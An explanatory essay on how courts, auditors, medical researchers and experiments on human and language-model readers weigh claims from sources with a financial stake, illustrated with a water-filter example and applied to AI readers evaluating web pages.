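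A judge can still exclude evidence of bias if the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as evidence. For instance, a jury might convict a defendant because it dislikes his gang.

### Statements made outside the courtroom

A witness in court takes an oath and answers the other side's questions, but someone who wrote a letter three years ago did neither when writing it. US courts therefore start by excluding hearsay, a statement made outside the trial and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Almost everything an AI reader reads would be hearsay in this sense. Other rules let some of these statements in, and three of those rules deal with the speaker's interests.

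Under Rule 804(b)(3), courts can admit a statement against interest when the person who made it cannot testify. The statement must have been so damaging to that person's money, property or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. If it exposed the speaker to criminal liability and a party offers it in a criminal case, corroborating circumstances must also clearly indicate that it is trustworthy.

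In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court narrowly read the rule that admits statements against the speaker's interest. Police found 19 kilograms of cocaine in a car that Harris was driving. He admitted that he knew about the drugs, but told an investigator that they belonged to Williamson. When Harris refused to testify at Williamson's trial, the prosecution offered his whole account as a statement against interest. The Court held that the rule admits only the parts that incriminate the speaker. Harris hurt himself by admitting that he was carrying cocaine, but he might have earned a lighter sentence by naming a more important culprit. The Court observed that mixing falsehood with truth is an effective way to lie, especially when the truth seems persuasive because it incriminates the speaker.

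Likewise, the filter company's admission that its filter is slow does nothing to prove its claim about lead in the next sentence.

Rule 801(d)(2) allows one side in a lawsuit to use the other side's statements against it. The speaker need not have lost anything by making the statement, or even have known whether it was true. The first point distinguishes this rule from the one on statements against interest, though people often confuse the two. In *Mahlandt v. Wild Canid Survival & Research Center* (1978), a small boy was injured in a yard where an employee of a wildlife centre kept a wolf. The employee had seen nothing, but he left a note for the centre's president reporting that the wolf had bitten a child. The appeal court held that the jury should have heard about the note, and ordered a new trial.

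This rule is based more on fairness between opponents than on accuracy. A party can hardly complain that it couldn't cross-examine itself, and it can explain in court what it meant. The rule only lets a party introduce its opponent's statements, so the centre could not have used it to introduce its own note declaring the wolf innocent.

### Records made for work and records made for court

Rule 803(6) lets courts admit a business's routine records if someone with knowledge of the event supplied the information at or near the time and the business regularly makes such records as part of its work. A judge can still exclude a record if the opponent shows that its source or method of preparation makes it untrustworthy. The rule relies on the business's own need for accuracy. For example, staff would soon complain if a company recorded its payroll wrongly.

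*Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), which the Supreme Court decided under an earlier statute on business records, concerned a collision at a railway crossing that killed Hoffman's wife. Two days after the accident, the train's driver described it to a railway official and a state representative. He died before the trial, and the railway tried to introduce his statement as a business record because it regularly took such statements after accidents. The Court refused to admit it because a railway needs records such as timetables and payrolls to run trains, whereas the main use of an accident report was "in litigating, not in railroading". Self-serving statements do not become the kind of record the statute was meant to cover just because a business takes them regularly.

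An expert can also prepare evidence with a lawsuit in mind. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, two families claimed that the morning sickness drug Bendectin had caused their children's limb defects. The Supreme Court ruled in 1993 that judges must check whether scientific testimony is reliable before a jury hears it, and sent the case back to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. In 1995, that court gave great weight to whether the experts' conclusions came from research they had done independently of the litigation. None of the families' experts had studied the drug's effect on limb defects before lawyers hired them to testify in this or related cases.

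Under the 1995 opinion, experts who work only for a lawsuit can still testify, but the side that calls them must provide other objective evidence that their methods are sound, such as publication in a peer-reviewed journal. The families could not provide such evidence, and they lost. The court made an exception for fields such as fingerprint analysis, which exist largely to serve the courts. It also accepted that experts charge for their time, so payment alone does not discredit them.

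A judge who asked only whether a study was done for court would miss other kinds of stake. A manufacturer that tests its product before any lawsuit begins has done research independent of litigation, but it may still hope to use the results to sell the product.

The rule on bias is the only one of these that leaves testimony in the case and changes its weight. Courts normally exclude a statement that fails the conditions of Rule 804(b)(3), 801(d)(2) or 803(6) unless another rule admits it, and they also exclude expert evidence that fails the *Daubert* check. Even after a note or record is admitted, the other side can still argue that its author had a reason to slant it, and jurors may give it no weight.

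### How auditors rank evidence

Auditors check whether a company's financial statements are accurate, and most of the documents they read come from the company. (The company also pays them, which gives them a stake that other rules try to control.) Auditors cannot exclude evidence from interested parties, because nobody else has the accounts. So they rank the evidence by reliability and look for more reliable evidence where they need it.

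For companies listed in the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's *AS 1105* ranks audit evidence by reliability. Evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it. Evidence the auditor obtains directly ranks above evidence obtained indirectly, and original documents rank above copies, whose reliability depends on who converted and stored them. Information produced by the company is more reliable when the company has effective controls over it, such as limits on who can change an entry.

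The international standard, ISA 500, contains a very similar list and adds that documents are more reliable than spoken statements. The UK edition, the Financial Reporting Council's *ISA (UK) 500* (2020), warns that these generalisations have important exceptions. An independent source may not know the subject, like the neighbour in the filter example, and an expert hired by the company may lack objectivity, like the chemist. The auditor has to check for both problems.

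The FRC also counts a property firm as an external source when it publishes a price index for anyone to use. If the same firm values a building at the owner's request, the auditor must treat it as the owner's expert and examine its objectivity. The firm's general reliability may be the same in both cases, but in the second it has a client who may prefer one answer.

Under both standards, more evidence may not make up for poor evidence. The PCAOB's is firmer, in that auditors cannot compensate for poor-quality evidence by collecting more of the same type. For example, fifty copies of a manufacturer's claim would not make up for the claim's poor quality.

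The US auditing standard recently became stricter about outside documents that auditors get through the company they are auditing. Paragraph .10A, which the PCAOB (2025) applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, requires auditors to evaluate the reliability of electronic information that the company received from outside and then gave to them. They must find out where the information came from and how the company handled it, and then test either whether the company altered it or whether its controls would have prevented that. The PCAOB's staff guidance, *Evaluating the Reliability of External Information*, gives the example of invoices that a company receives from suppliers and stores as PDF files.

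The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) is revising ISA 500 too, though the existing version remains in force in 2026. It published a draft in August. The Australian standard-setter's consultation paper, *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (AUASB, 2026), says the draft would require auditors to "evaluate" the reliability of information, where they now have to "consider" it. The draft also names absence of bias and credibility as attributes of reliable information, along with accuracy, completeness and authenticity. Comments are due by 15 December 2026, according to the IAASB's *Latest On Our Projects* (2026), and its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) sets a target of the end of 2027 for the final standard.

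### Checking a customer's debt

Suppose the filter manufacturer's accounts show that a chain of shops owed it $400,000 on 31 December. A company that wants to impress investors has a reason to overstate this figure, so the auditor checks it.

A sale recorded in a company's accounts is only the company's claim. The auditor can compare it with the invoice, but the company wrote that too. A delivery note signed by the shops is better evidence because an outsider made it, although the auditor must still consider whether the company could have altered its copy. Asking the sales manager may clear up a detail or reveal something unexpected, but under AS 1105 asking the company's staff is never sufficient evidence by itself.

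So the auditor writes to the shops that owe the company money. This is called an external confirmation, and its value depends on the shops replying directly to the auditor. The auditor chooses which debts to confirm, checks the addresses, sends the requests and receives the replies, so the company has no opportunity to change them. The detailed standards for this procedure are AS 2310 in the United States and ISA 505 internationally.

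A positive request asks the customer to reply whether or not it agrees with the stated amount. A negative request asks for a reply only if the customer disagrees, and provides much weaker evidence because silence may mean that nobody opened the letter. The auditor can also leave the amount blank for the customer to fill in. Fewer customers answer because this takes more effort, but those who do can't simply sign the company's figure.

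The shops reply that they owed $340,000, because they had returned $60,000 worth of filters on 20 December. They too have a stake, since they want to owe less. Their admission that they owed $340,000 is strong evidence because it goes against that interest, but their claim about the returned filters favours them and needs checking. The carrier's record shows that the filters reached the manufacturer's warehouse on 22 December, so the accounts overstated the debt by $60,000.

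In February the shops pay the $340,000, and the auditor sees the payment on a statement obtained from the bank. The payment supports the claim that the debt existed and was worth that much. But according to the FRC's standard, later payment does not necessarily prove that the company recorded the sale in the right period. A reply from the shops confirming the balance would not reveal a side agreement that let them return unsold stock, unless the auditor asked about one. If the manufacturer's chief executive owned the shops, their reply would be little better as evidence than the company's own accounts.

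The auditor would use a different method to find debts that the company had left out. If a company wants to hide debts to its suppliers, checking the bills it has recorded won't reveal them. The FRC suggests looking at later payments, unpaid invoices and the suppliers' own statements. A reader who suspects selective reporting likewise has to look beyond the documents that the interested party has chosen to show.

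Near the end of the audit, the company's managers sign a letter stating, among other things, that they have given the auditor all the relevant information. These written representations do not replace other evidence under either the US standard (AS 2805) or the international one (ISA 580). The managers who sign the letter are responsible for the accounts, so an auditor who relied on it alone would be supporting their claims with their own word. The letter still prevents misunderstandings and makes it harder for managers to say later that nobody asked. On a question such as whether they intend to close a factory, there may be little other evidence, and the FRC suggests comparing what they say with how often they have carried out their stated plans. A refusal to sign is itself evidence, and under ISA 580 an auditor who cannot get the essential representations must decline to give any opinion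 on the accounts.

### What an AI reader could adopt

The IAASB published a first guide on quality management for AI-enabled audit tools in November 2026, according to *International News* (2026), the news page of Singapore's accountancy institute, ISCA. The guide covers how audit firms check the tools they use, not how a model should weigh a sales page. Applying the rules on witnesses and company records to AI readers is an inference from how those rules work among people, and only an experiment could show whether they would make a model more accurate.

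The clearest lesson from the nineteenth century is to weigh interested testimony instead of excluding it. When researching a water filter, for example, a model that ignored every manufacturer's website would miss the certificate number, the test conditions and any admission that the filter fails in hard water, which may not be available anywhere else. Exclusion could still make sense for a document that is almost all persuasion, particularly if the model tends to believe whatever it reads. Something other than the model would then have to screen the document, as a judge screens evidence for a jury, because a model can't be sure of ignoring a page it has already read.

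An AI reader could also ask what a document was for. The company's internal test log is closer to the payroll in *Palmer v. Hoffman*, and its brochure to the accident report. A manual that tells installers to change the cartridge after 300 litres casts doubt on an advertised life of 1,000 litres, because installers need a figure that works. But a company that sells cartridges profits from frequent changes, so it has a stake in the manual's figure too.

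An AI reader could learn from auditors to demand corroboration in proportion to the author's stake. When a company has hired a specialist, AS 1105 requires more persuasive evidence the more the company can influence the specialist's judgment, the greater the risk of error and the more the conclusion depends on the specialist's work, and less when the specialist is more skilled. A model could likewise accept a manufacturer's word for the colour of its water filter, look for a second source on how fast the water flows, and insist on an independent test before telling the parents of a small child that the water is free of lead.

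Finally, it could record who supplied each piece of evidence and how it arrived. For the water filter, the record might look like this:

| Evidence | Who made it | How it reached the reader | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Removes 99% of lead" | Manufacturer | Manufacturer's product page | An interested party's claim |
| Test certificate showing 99% | Laboratory hired by the manufacturer | PDF on the manufacturer's website | Some support, if the file is genuine |
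| The same certificate, with a limit of 300 litres | The same laboratory | Laboratory's own register | Confirms the test and reveals a condition that the PDF left out |
| "Removes 99% of lead" | Retailer, copying the manufacturer | Retailer's website | Nothing new |

The second and third rows describe the same test, so a reader should count it once. The third is more reliable because the manufacturer has not handled it, though the manufacturer still paid for the test and may have chosen which samples to send. If a model kept only the sentence "tests show 99%", people relying on its answer could not recover any of these details.

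### What an AI reader lacks

Courts trust interested witnesses largely because they can be questioned in court. Brougham wanted to hear the parties because their opponents would question them in public. An AI reader is closer to a Georgia jury before the *Ferguson* decision. Georgia was the last state to bar criminal defendants from testifying under oath. It let them make an unsworn statement instead. The prosecution could not cross-examine them on it, and the jury could weigh it as it saw fit. The Supreme Court objected that a defendant's own lawyer could not question him either, so he might leave out something important.

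The author of a web page is not under oath, and the penalties for exaggeration range from nothing to heavy fines. The author also decides how much to say. An AI reader may be able to question a company's customer service, but it cannot compel an answer, and any reply would come from the same interested party.

Auditors depend on similar powers. A company that withholds its records risks losing the auditor's approval of its accounts, so its silence is informative. An AI reader can infer less when a manufacturer ignores its request for the other four lead tests, because the manufacturer risks very little by not replying. It may have something to hide, or it may never have read the message.

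External confirmation carries over best to AI readers. A model that can browse the web can look up a certificate in the laboratory's own register, and one that can send email could ask the laboratory directly. The model would have to find the laboratory's site or email address independently, since a link on the manufacturer's page might lead to a site the manufacturer also runs. Auditors have the same worry about addresses a company gives them, but they can usually learn more about who controls them.

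A court has to decide for one side or the other, and uses the burden of proof to settle cases in which the evidence is too weak. An AI reader can instead tell the shopper that only the manufacturer vouches for the figure, and estimate how likely the figure is to be true. The audit standards would not help with that estimate, because they rank an independent laboratory above a company's own records without specifying how much more often the laboratory is right.

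## How far do financial interests distort research, and do human readers correct for it?

Medical researchers have tried to measure how much a company's stake in its own product affects published results. They can do this because most clinical trial reports name their funders, and because thousands of trials make the same sort of comparison, testing whether one treatment works better than another.

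The main pooled estimate comes from *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a review published by Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence. The 2017 version is still current. It covers 75 papers that compared studies funded by drug and device companies with studies funded in other ways. According to Sismondo's *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (2021), those papers draw on more than 8,000 trials.

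In one review, company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. They had only four papers on harms, too few to tell whether funding made a difference.

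Standard checks of study quality did not explain the gap. Lundh and colleagues found no difference between company-funded and other studies in how they randomly assigned patients to treatments, kept track of them or reported the planned outcomes. Company-funded studies did better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results only 0.83 times as often as those of other studies, so a reader who relies on the last sentence of an abstract is more exposed to the sponsor's influence than one who reads the results.

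The average covers very different cases. Absolutely Maybe, a blog on research evidence, notes that the review doesn't define sponsorship precisely or separate large contributions from small ones. The effect also varies by field. In *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship*, which examined reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect weight, three of the four reviews sponsored by sweetener companies had favourable results, compared with one of 23 without industry sponsors. For animal experiments on statins, which lower cholesterol, *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found larger effects in the studies that industry didn't sponsor, although the conclusions of industry-sponsored studies were still more favourable. One possible reason for the smaller industry estimates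 is that a company loses money if it overestimates a drug's effect in animals and then pays for human trials.

### How to get a favourable result honestly

A sponsor can get a favourable result without falsifying anything by choosing a comparator that its drug is likely to beat. If it tests a new painkiller against a placebo or a low dose of an older drug, every figure in the report may be accurate, but doctors may still not learn whether to switch. *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* (Lexchin et al., 2003) gave unsuitable comparators as one explanation for why sponsored studies favoured the sponsor's drug more often. Its odds ratio of 4.05 looks far larger than Cochrane's risk ratio of 1.27, partly because the two measures differ. If half of independent studies favoured a drug, an odds ratio of 4.05 would mean that 80% of sponsored ones did, which is a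 risk ratio of 1.6.

The rules of a trial can also help one side. MDedge, a medical news site, describes an analysis of 62 trials. In 34 of them, the rules on dose changes or supporting medication favoured the new treatment. Only six had rules that favoured the comparison group.

The choice of what to measure can also bias a trial. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for what patients care about, such as cholesterol level instead of heart attacks. It usually responds sooner, but a drug can improve it without making anyone live longer. *The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials* (2017) found that trials with for-profit funding had higher odds of a favourable outcome, and linked the difference mainly to surrogate endpoints.

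Finally, a company can leave a disappointing trial unpublished. Lexchin and colleagues found that research funded by drug companies was less likely to be published than other research.

### From a risk ratio to a likelihood ratio

Cochrane's figure compares sponsored studies with others. Bayes' rule requires a comparison between true and false claims, so applying it to Cochrane's figure takes several assumptions.

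Suppose that half of independent trials favour the new treatment, which is close to what Ridker and Torres found in cardiovascular trials published from 2000 to 2005. According to Scientific American's *Can the Source of Funding for Medical Research Affect the Results?*, 49.0% of the trials with non-profit funding favoured the newer treatment, compared with 67.2% of those with only for-profit funding. Suppose also that independent trials are as accurate as the tester of water filters, favouring 80% of treatments that really are better and 10% of those that aren't. Then about 57% of the treatments must be better, since 0.57 × 0.80 + 0.43 × 0.10 is about 0.50.

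If Cochrane's ratio applies, 63.5% of company-funded trials are favourable. The second row of the table shows what follows if companies test treatments as good as those in other trials, and their influence turns the same share of unfavourable results into favourable ones whether or not the treatment is better. That share has to be 27%, because unfavourable results fall from 50% of the total to 36.5%. The third row shows what follows if companies have no influence on results but test better treatments.

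| Trial | Favourable if the treatment is better | Favourable if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | Probability it is better, before the trial | After a favourable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| Company-funded, if the gap is all influence | 0.85 | 0.34 | 2.5 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Company-funded, if the gap is all better treatments | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 | 0.76 | 0.96 |

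So a risk ratio of 1.27, which looks modest, could justify a large discount, from 8 to 2.5. (The ends of Cochrane's confidence interval give 3.3 and 2.0.) The 2.5 doesn't depend much on how accurate the independent trials are. If they wrongly favoured only 5% of inferior treatments, their ratio would double to 16, but the company's would rise only to 2.8, because most of its false positives come from influence rather than chance. But the same risk ratio is also compatible with no discount, and even with trusting the company's result more than an independent one.

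Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, distinguished between these explanations by comparing trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics that tested exactly the same drugs against each other under different sponsors. A drug looked substantially more effective when its manufacturer had paid for the trial, which should not happen if companies merely picked better drugs. In an example from ScienceBlog, the antidepressant Effexor came out ahead of Prozac, another antidepressant, in 12 of the 14 trials that Effexor's maker, Wyeth, funded alone, and in one of three with other funding. Over the whole data set, removing the effect of sponsorship would cut the sponsored drug's apparent advantage by about half, according to Health Tech World's *Bias found when drug manufacturers fund clinical trials*.

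This is good evidence that some discount is due, at least for psychiatric drugs, but the 2.5 is only a rough guide. Oostrom found that dosage, length and the kinds of patients enrolled explained little of the difference, and that publication bias was important. If companies mostly hide whole trials, the right ratio depends on how many trials of the same drug they ran, as it did with the filter company's five tests. She also found that pre-registration may help. Pre-registering a trial means publicly recording it before it starts, so others can notice if the results never appear.

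### Stakes that nobody discloses

A reader can discount for an author's stake only if it knows about the stake. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, checked how often published papers disclose one. They used OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly works, to find 295 articles about social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. They then looked for years in which each of the 1,210 authors had been employed by, received funding from or collaborated with staff at Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They verified every funding and employment tie by hand. An article counted as tied to industry if at least one author had a tie within the journal's own disclosure period, which runs from three years at *Nature* to five at *Science*.

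By this measure, 49% of the articles had ties. Only 20% disclosed a link to industry anywhere in the text, including the authors' affiliations and acknowledgements, and 13% did so in a formal statement of competing interests. Of the 227 articles that declared no competing interests, 42% had ties. Such a declaration is therefore very weak evidence that an article has no ties, since it lowers the probability of a tie only from 49% to 42%.

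This study counted some ties that may not give a scientist a stake in the result. The most common kind was collaboration, and a scientist who once wrote a paper with a Google employee may gain nothing from a favourable finding about Twitter. But the search could not detect shareholdings, most consulting or unannounced gifts. When the researchers compared public records with the CVs of journal editors, the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. The researchers regard their estimates as a lower bound.

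The study found that ties were unusually common in research on people who share misinformation and rare in research on how platforms work. It did not test whether tied papers reached different findings on the same question. Companies may have steered scientists towards studying people who share misinformation, or supported scientists who already preferred that topic. Either way, a reader could discount every paper correctly and still get a one-sided picture of the field.

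Medicine has had stricter disclosure rules for longer, but they have not solved the problem. In *Most Medical Papers Didn't Disclose Industry Payments*, Mesa describes an analysis of 62 trial reports that two leading medical journals published in 2017. It found that 81% of the authors failed to disclose payments from industry.

### What physicians do with a funding statement

Aaron Kesselheim and eight colleagues (2012) tested whether physicians discount a trial when they know who paid for it. They invented three drugs (lampytinib for cholesterol, bondaglutaraz for diabetes and provasinab for angina) and wrote abstracts of trials that were strong, middling or weak in design. The strong trial of lampytinib, for example, was double-blind, lasted 36 months and counted heart attacks, strokes and deaths, while the weak one was unblinded, lasted four months and measured only cholesterol. Each abstract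 either named no funder or said the trial was funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) or by a drug company that the lead author consulted for. That made 27 versions, all reporting statistically significant benefits of similar size.

The researchers approached 503 American internists, and 269 replied. Each read three abstracts, one for each drug, covering all three levels of rigour and all three funding statements, and rated them from 1 to 7. Naming a company as the funder, rather than naming none, reduced the odds of a higher rating for rigour (odds ratio 0.63), for confidence in the results (0.71) and for willingness to prescribe the drug (0.68), according to the passages Science-Based Medicine quotes. The gap between company and NIH funding was larger, with the odds of a higher rating roughly twice as high for the NIH.

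Only the comparison with no named funder isolates the effect of a financial stake. According to Scientific American, the NIH funds so few applicants that its name is a mark of quality, so naming it also gives readers evidence of general reliability. The case was fictional, as in the experiments with referral bonuses, so the right discount is unknown.

Two later experiments found no clear discount. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014) gave 354 French general practitioners one abstract each, adapted from 75 real company-funded trials. Confidence in the conclusions, on a scale from 0 to 10, was 0.2 points higher when the abstract named the funder and 0.4 points lower when it also listed the authors' conflicts of interest, but neither difference was statistically significant. The experiment was designed to detect a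 large effect, and the result for abstracts that also listed conflicts is compatible with a drop of up to 1.3 points.

Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, asked 395 Dutch psychiatrists to judge a trial of an invented antipsychotic. They rated its credibility at 4.64 out of 10 when a company had funded it and 4.76 when the abstract mentioned no such funding. Yet the same psychiatrists gave an average of 8.0 out of 10 to the statement that a drug company can influence study results, so they believed in the bias but did not correct for it when judging the abstract.

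The psychiatrists found a favourable result less credible than an unfavourable one (4.29 against 5.10), but the gap was the same whoever had funded the study. For a calibrated reader, the gap would have depended on the funder, because a company that reports that its own drug is no better than the standard treatment and has worse side effects is making a statement against its own interest.

Differences in study design may explain part of the disagreement. The physicians in Kesselheim's study saw three abstracts with three different funding statements, and the contrast could have drawn their attention to the funder. The French and Dutch doctors saw only one abstract. If the contrast mattered, readers may need a prompt to use what they already know about funding.

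### Does a rigorous trial deserve the same discount?

Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012) that physicians downgraded company-funded research by similar amounts whether the trial was strong or weak. His team found this worrying. They argued that doctors should judge a trial mainly by its methods, and that excessive scepticism could keep them from acting on sound results. Because companies pay for many of the most important drug trials, this could harm patients as well as the researchers. Jeffrey Drazen, then editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, supported this view in an editorial titled "Believe the Data".

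Sterne (2013), in *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source*, raised a related objection to treating all company-funded trials as at high risk of bias, noting that highly skilled and experienced professionals tend to run them. A reader who has already checked a trial's methods and then marks it down for its funder might penalise good work without reason.

The reply is that a study's report doesn't show everything that can go wrong with the study. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* lists withheld data, unpublished negative findings and ghostwriting. If these are more common in company-funded research, it is rational to trust that research less, although how much less is unclear. David Gorski, the surgeon who wrote the Science-Based Medicine article, adds that selective reporting can spoil even the best-designed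 trial.

Cochrane's results support the reply, since company-funded studies did as well as others on the standard checks and still produced more favourable results. But the objection is right that the discount should not be a fixed penalty. Blinding should not reduce the part of the discount that is due to badly chosen comparators and unpublished trials, because it prevents neither. Pre-registration, comparison with the best existing treatment and full publication of the data do address these problems, so evidence from a company that takes all these precautions should be discounted less than evidence from one whose trial only passes the standard checks.

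The physicians' ratings of rigour still depended far more on the strength of the trial than on who funded it. The odds of a higher rating were nearly eight times as great for strong trials as for weak ones, so the physicians would usually have rated a strong company-funded trial above a weak NIH-funded one.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

The physicians read fixed texts, but an adviser who knows that the listener has been warned can change the advice. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) studied this situation in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, and Cain's dissertation of the same name describes the experiment in detail.

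In the experiment, 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University acted as advisers or estimators. The estimators guessed how much money was in each of six jars of coins, which they saw for about ten seconds from three feet away. The advisers could examine the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator guessed accurately, while others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In one of the two groups with this conflict of interest, a note in large bold type directly below the suggestion disclosed the conflict to the estimator. The jars held $18.16 on average.

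| Adviser's incentive | Average suggestion | Average guess | Average error of guess | Estimator's average pay per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate guess, disclosed | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 | $1.64 |
| High guess, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 | $1.59 |
| High guess, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 | $1.25 |

Disclosure made the advisers exaggerate more. Their suggestions exceeded their own private estimates by $3.32 when the conflict was secret and by $7.10 when the estimator knew about it. Cain gives two possible reasons. Advisers may inflate their advice to offset the discount they expect, as in economic models of cheap talk. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which he calls moral licensing.

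Estimators did not correct enough. Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4.00, but the gap between suggestion and guess grew by only about $2.50, and that increase was not statistically significant. Their errors did grow significantly. The students tended to underestimate the jars' value even when they had no reason to mislead anyone, so inflated advice sometimes pushed guesses towards the truth. The average guess under disclosure was almost exactly right, but individual guesses were further out, some too high and others too low. Measured against the private estimates of the unconflicted advisers, which allows for the general underestimation, the average error still rose from $4.52 to $6.20.

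A second experiment, with 261 people, replaced the jars with houses in Pittsburgh, which participants could value more accurately. Each estimator kept the same adviser for four rounds. This time, knowing about the conflict led estimators to discount the advice significantly more, which tended to bring their guesses closer to the truth. But advisers again appeared to exaggerate more when they had to disclose their incentive. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average, and conflicted advisers suggested $236,137 when the incentive was secret and $255,394 when it was disclosed.

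Readers may find it hard to ignore a figure even when they know which way it is biased. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the US population, after suggesting an answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. They told some students that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low, and told others that it was random. The students' answers shifted strongly towards the suggested figures, and none of the warnings made a significant difference.

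Other experiments on disclosure have had more encouraging results. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in lab experiments where it is unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Doctors and researchers with a conflict of interest often believe what they say, so listeners have less reason to suspect them.

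### Learning to suspect a motive

Children begin to discount self-serving claims in the first years of school. In *The Development of Cynicism*, Mills and Keil (2005) told children in kindergarten, second grade and fourth grade, roughly ages five to ten, stories with ambiguous endings in which characters made claims that either served their own interests or went against them. Older children believed the self-serving claims less and accepted the claims that went against the speaker's interests. The Dutch psychiatrists failed to make this distinction. The stories tested how children respond to a speaker's stake in a particular claim, not to the speaker's record.

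In a second experiment, children explained why someone might make a false claim. According to the British Psychological Society, even six-year-olds tended to call the claim a lie if it served the speaker and a mistake if it didn't. Only the 12-year-olds often chose a third explanation, that wanting the claim to be true had biased the speaker without any intention to deceive. Cain thinks many adults also underestimate this kind of bias and therefore trust advisers who have conflicts of interest but seem sincere.

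## Do language models discount a source whose motive is known?

Oktar and colleagues found that adults believe a recommendation less as the adviser's bonus grows. Wu and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether language models do the same. Their three experiments used a guessing game, the recommendations from Oktar and colleagues' study, and real advertisements.

### Advice and a peek at the answer

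The game comes from Watson and Morgan's study of people. Two players look at pictures of blue and yellow circles and estimate how many more blue ones there are. The first player sees easy pictures. The second sees harder ones with the same answers, makes a guess, and then learns a number from the first player before guessing again. Sometimes this number is advice, which the rules allow to be dishonest. At other times it is the first player's actual guess, which the second player has "spied" on, so the first player could not choose what to reveal.

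Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet play both roles, and added clutter to the pictures to make the models less certain. Both models changed their guesses less after receiving advice than after spying. They also moved further towards the first player's number when a correct answer by either player paid both than when only the more accurate player earned anything. Only this pay-off result concerns a stake, because in the competitive game the first player gains if the second guesses wrong. The models reacted to the difference in pay-offs even more strongly than people had.

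People moved about 34% of the way towards advice and 37% towards a spied answer. With chain-of-thought prompting, where models write out their reasoning before answering, the models moved more than 60% of the way in three of the four comparisons. Wu and colleagues read this as a sign that reasoning can make models too trusting. But GPT-4o's first guess was right less than 20% of the time and Claude's about 40%, compared with 55% for people, so the models had more reason to rely on a player with a clearer picture.

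### Sixteen advisers

The second experiment varied the stake directly. The model read one of Oktar and colleagues' recommendations of a credit card, a house or a medicine, along with the adviser's identity and financial incentive. An estate agent on a commission of between 1% and 20% recommended the house. A doctor who had received up to $10,000 from the maker of an invented drug called Zorcidac recommended the medicine. These agents and doctors ranged from someone found online to the customer's own mother. Each setting had sixteen combinations of four advisers and four incentives.

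For every combination, the language model rated the quality of the offer from 0 to 100. In separate conversations, it rated how much the adviser cared about the customer and how much the adviser would value the payment. Wu and colleagues put these last two ratings into the rational model of vigilance, then compared the language model's offer ratings with the rational model's predictions and with the ratings people had given.

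| Model | Correlation with the rational model | Correlation with human judgments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1-8B (small) | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2-3B (small) | 0.35 | 0.55 |
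| Gemma 3-4B (small) | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The four large models without built-in reasoning did well on both measures, and the small ones did much worse. This is good evidence that large models from 2024 already judged an offer less favorably when its adviser had more to gain, at least when the prompt stated the payment plainly. Most models followed differences in payment more closely than differences between advisers.

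The stake was hard to overlook because each model rated all sixteen advisers in a single conversation, where little changed between questions except the adviser and the payment. A similar contrast may explain why doctors discounted company funding in the experiment that showed them several funding statements, but not clearly in those that showed only one. The contrast was even sharper for the models, whereas an AI reader that opens a single sales page has no other source to compare it with.

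### What the correlations measure

A correlation with the rational model is high if the language model's opinion of the offer rises and falls as its own ratings of the adviser and the payment imply it should. It measures the language model's consistency, but not whether the model discounts by the right amount.

Suppose the rational model predicts ratings of 70, 60, 45 and 25 for a credit card as the bonus rises from nothing to $1,000. A language model that answered 90, 88, 85 and 81 would have a perfect correlation of 1 with those predictions, because each drop in its ratings is one fifth of the predicted drop. The correlation would not show that the model barely discounts the sales pitch, lowering its rating by only 9 points for the largest bonus instead of the predicted 45.

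Any mistakes in the model's ratings of the adviser and the payment also carry over into the predictions. And because the offers were fictional, they had no true quality to compare with the model's opinion. Testing whether the discount is calibrated would require claims whose truth the researchers know.

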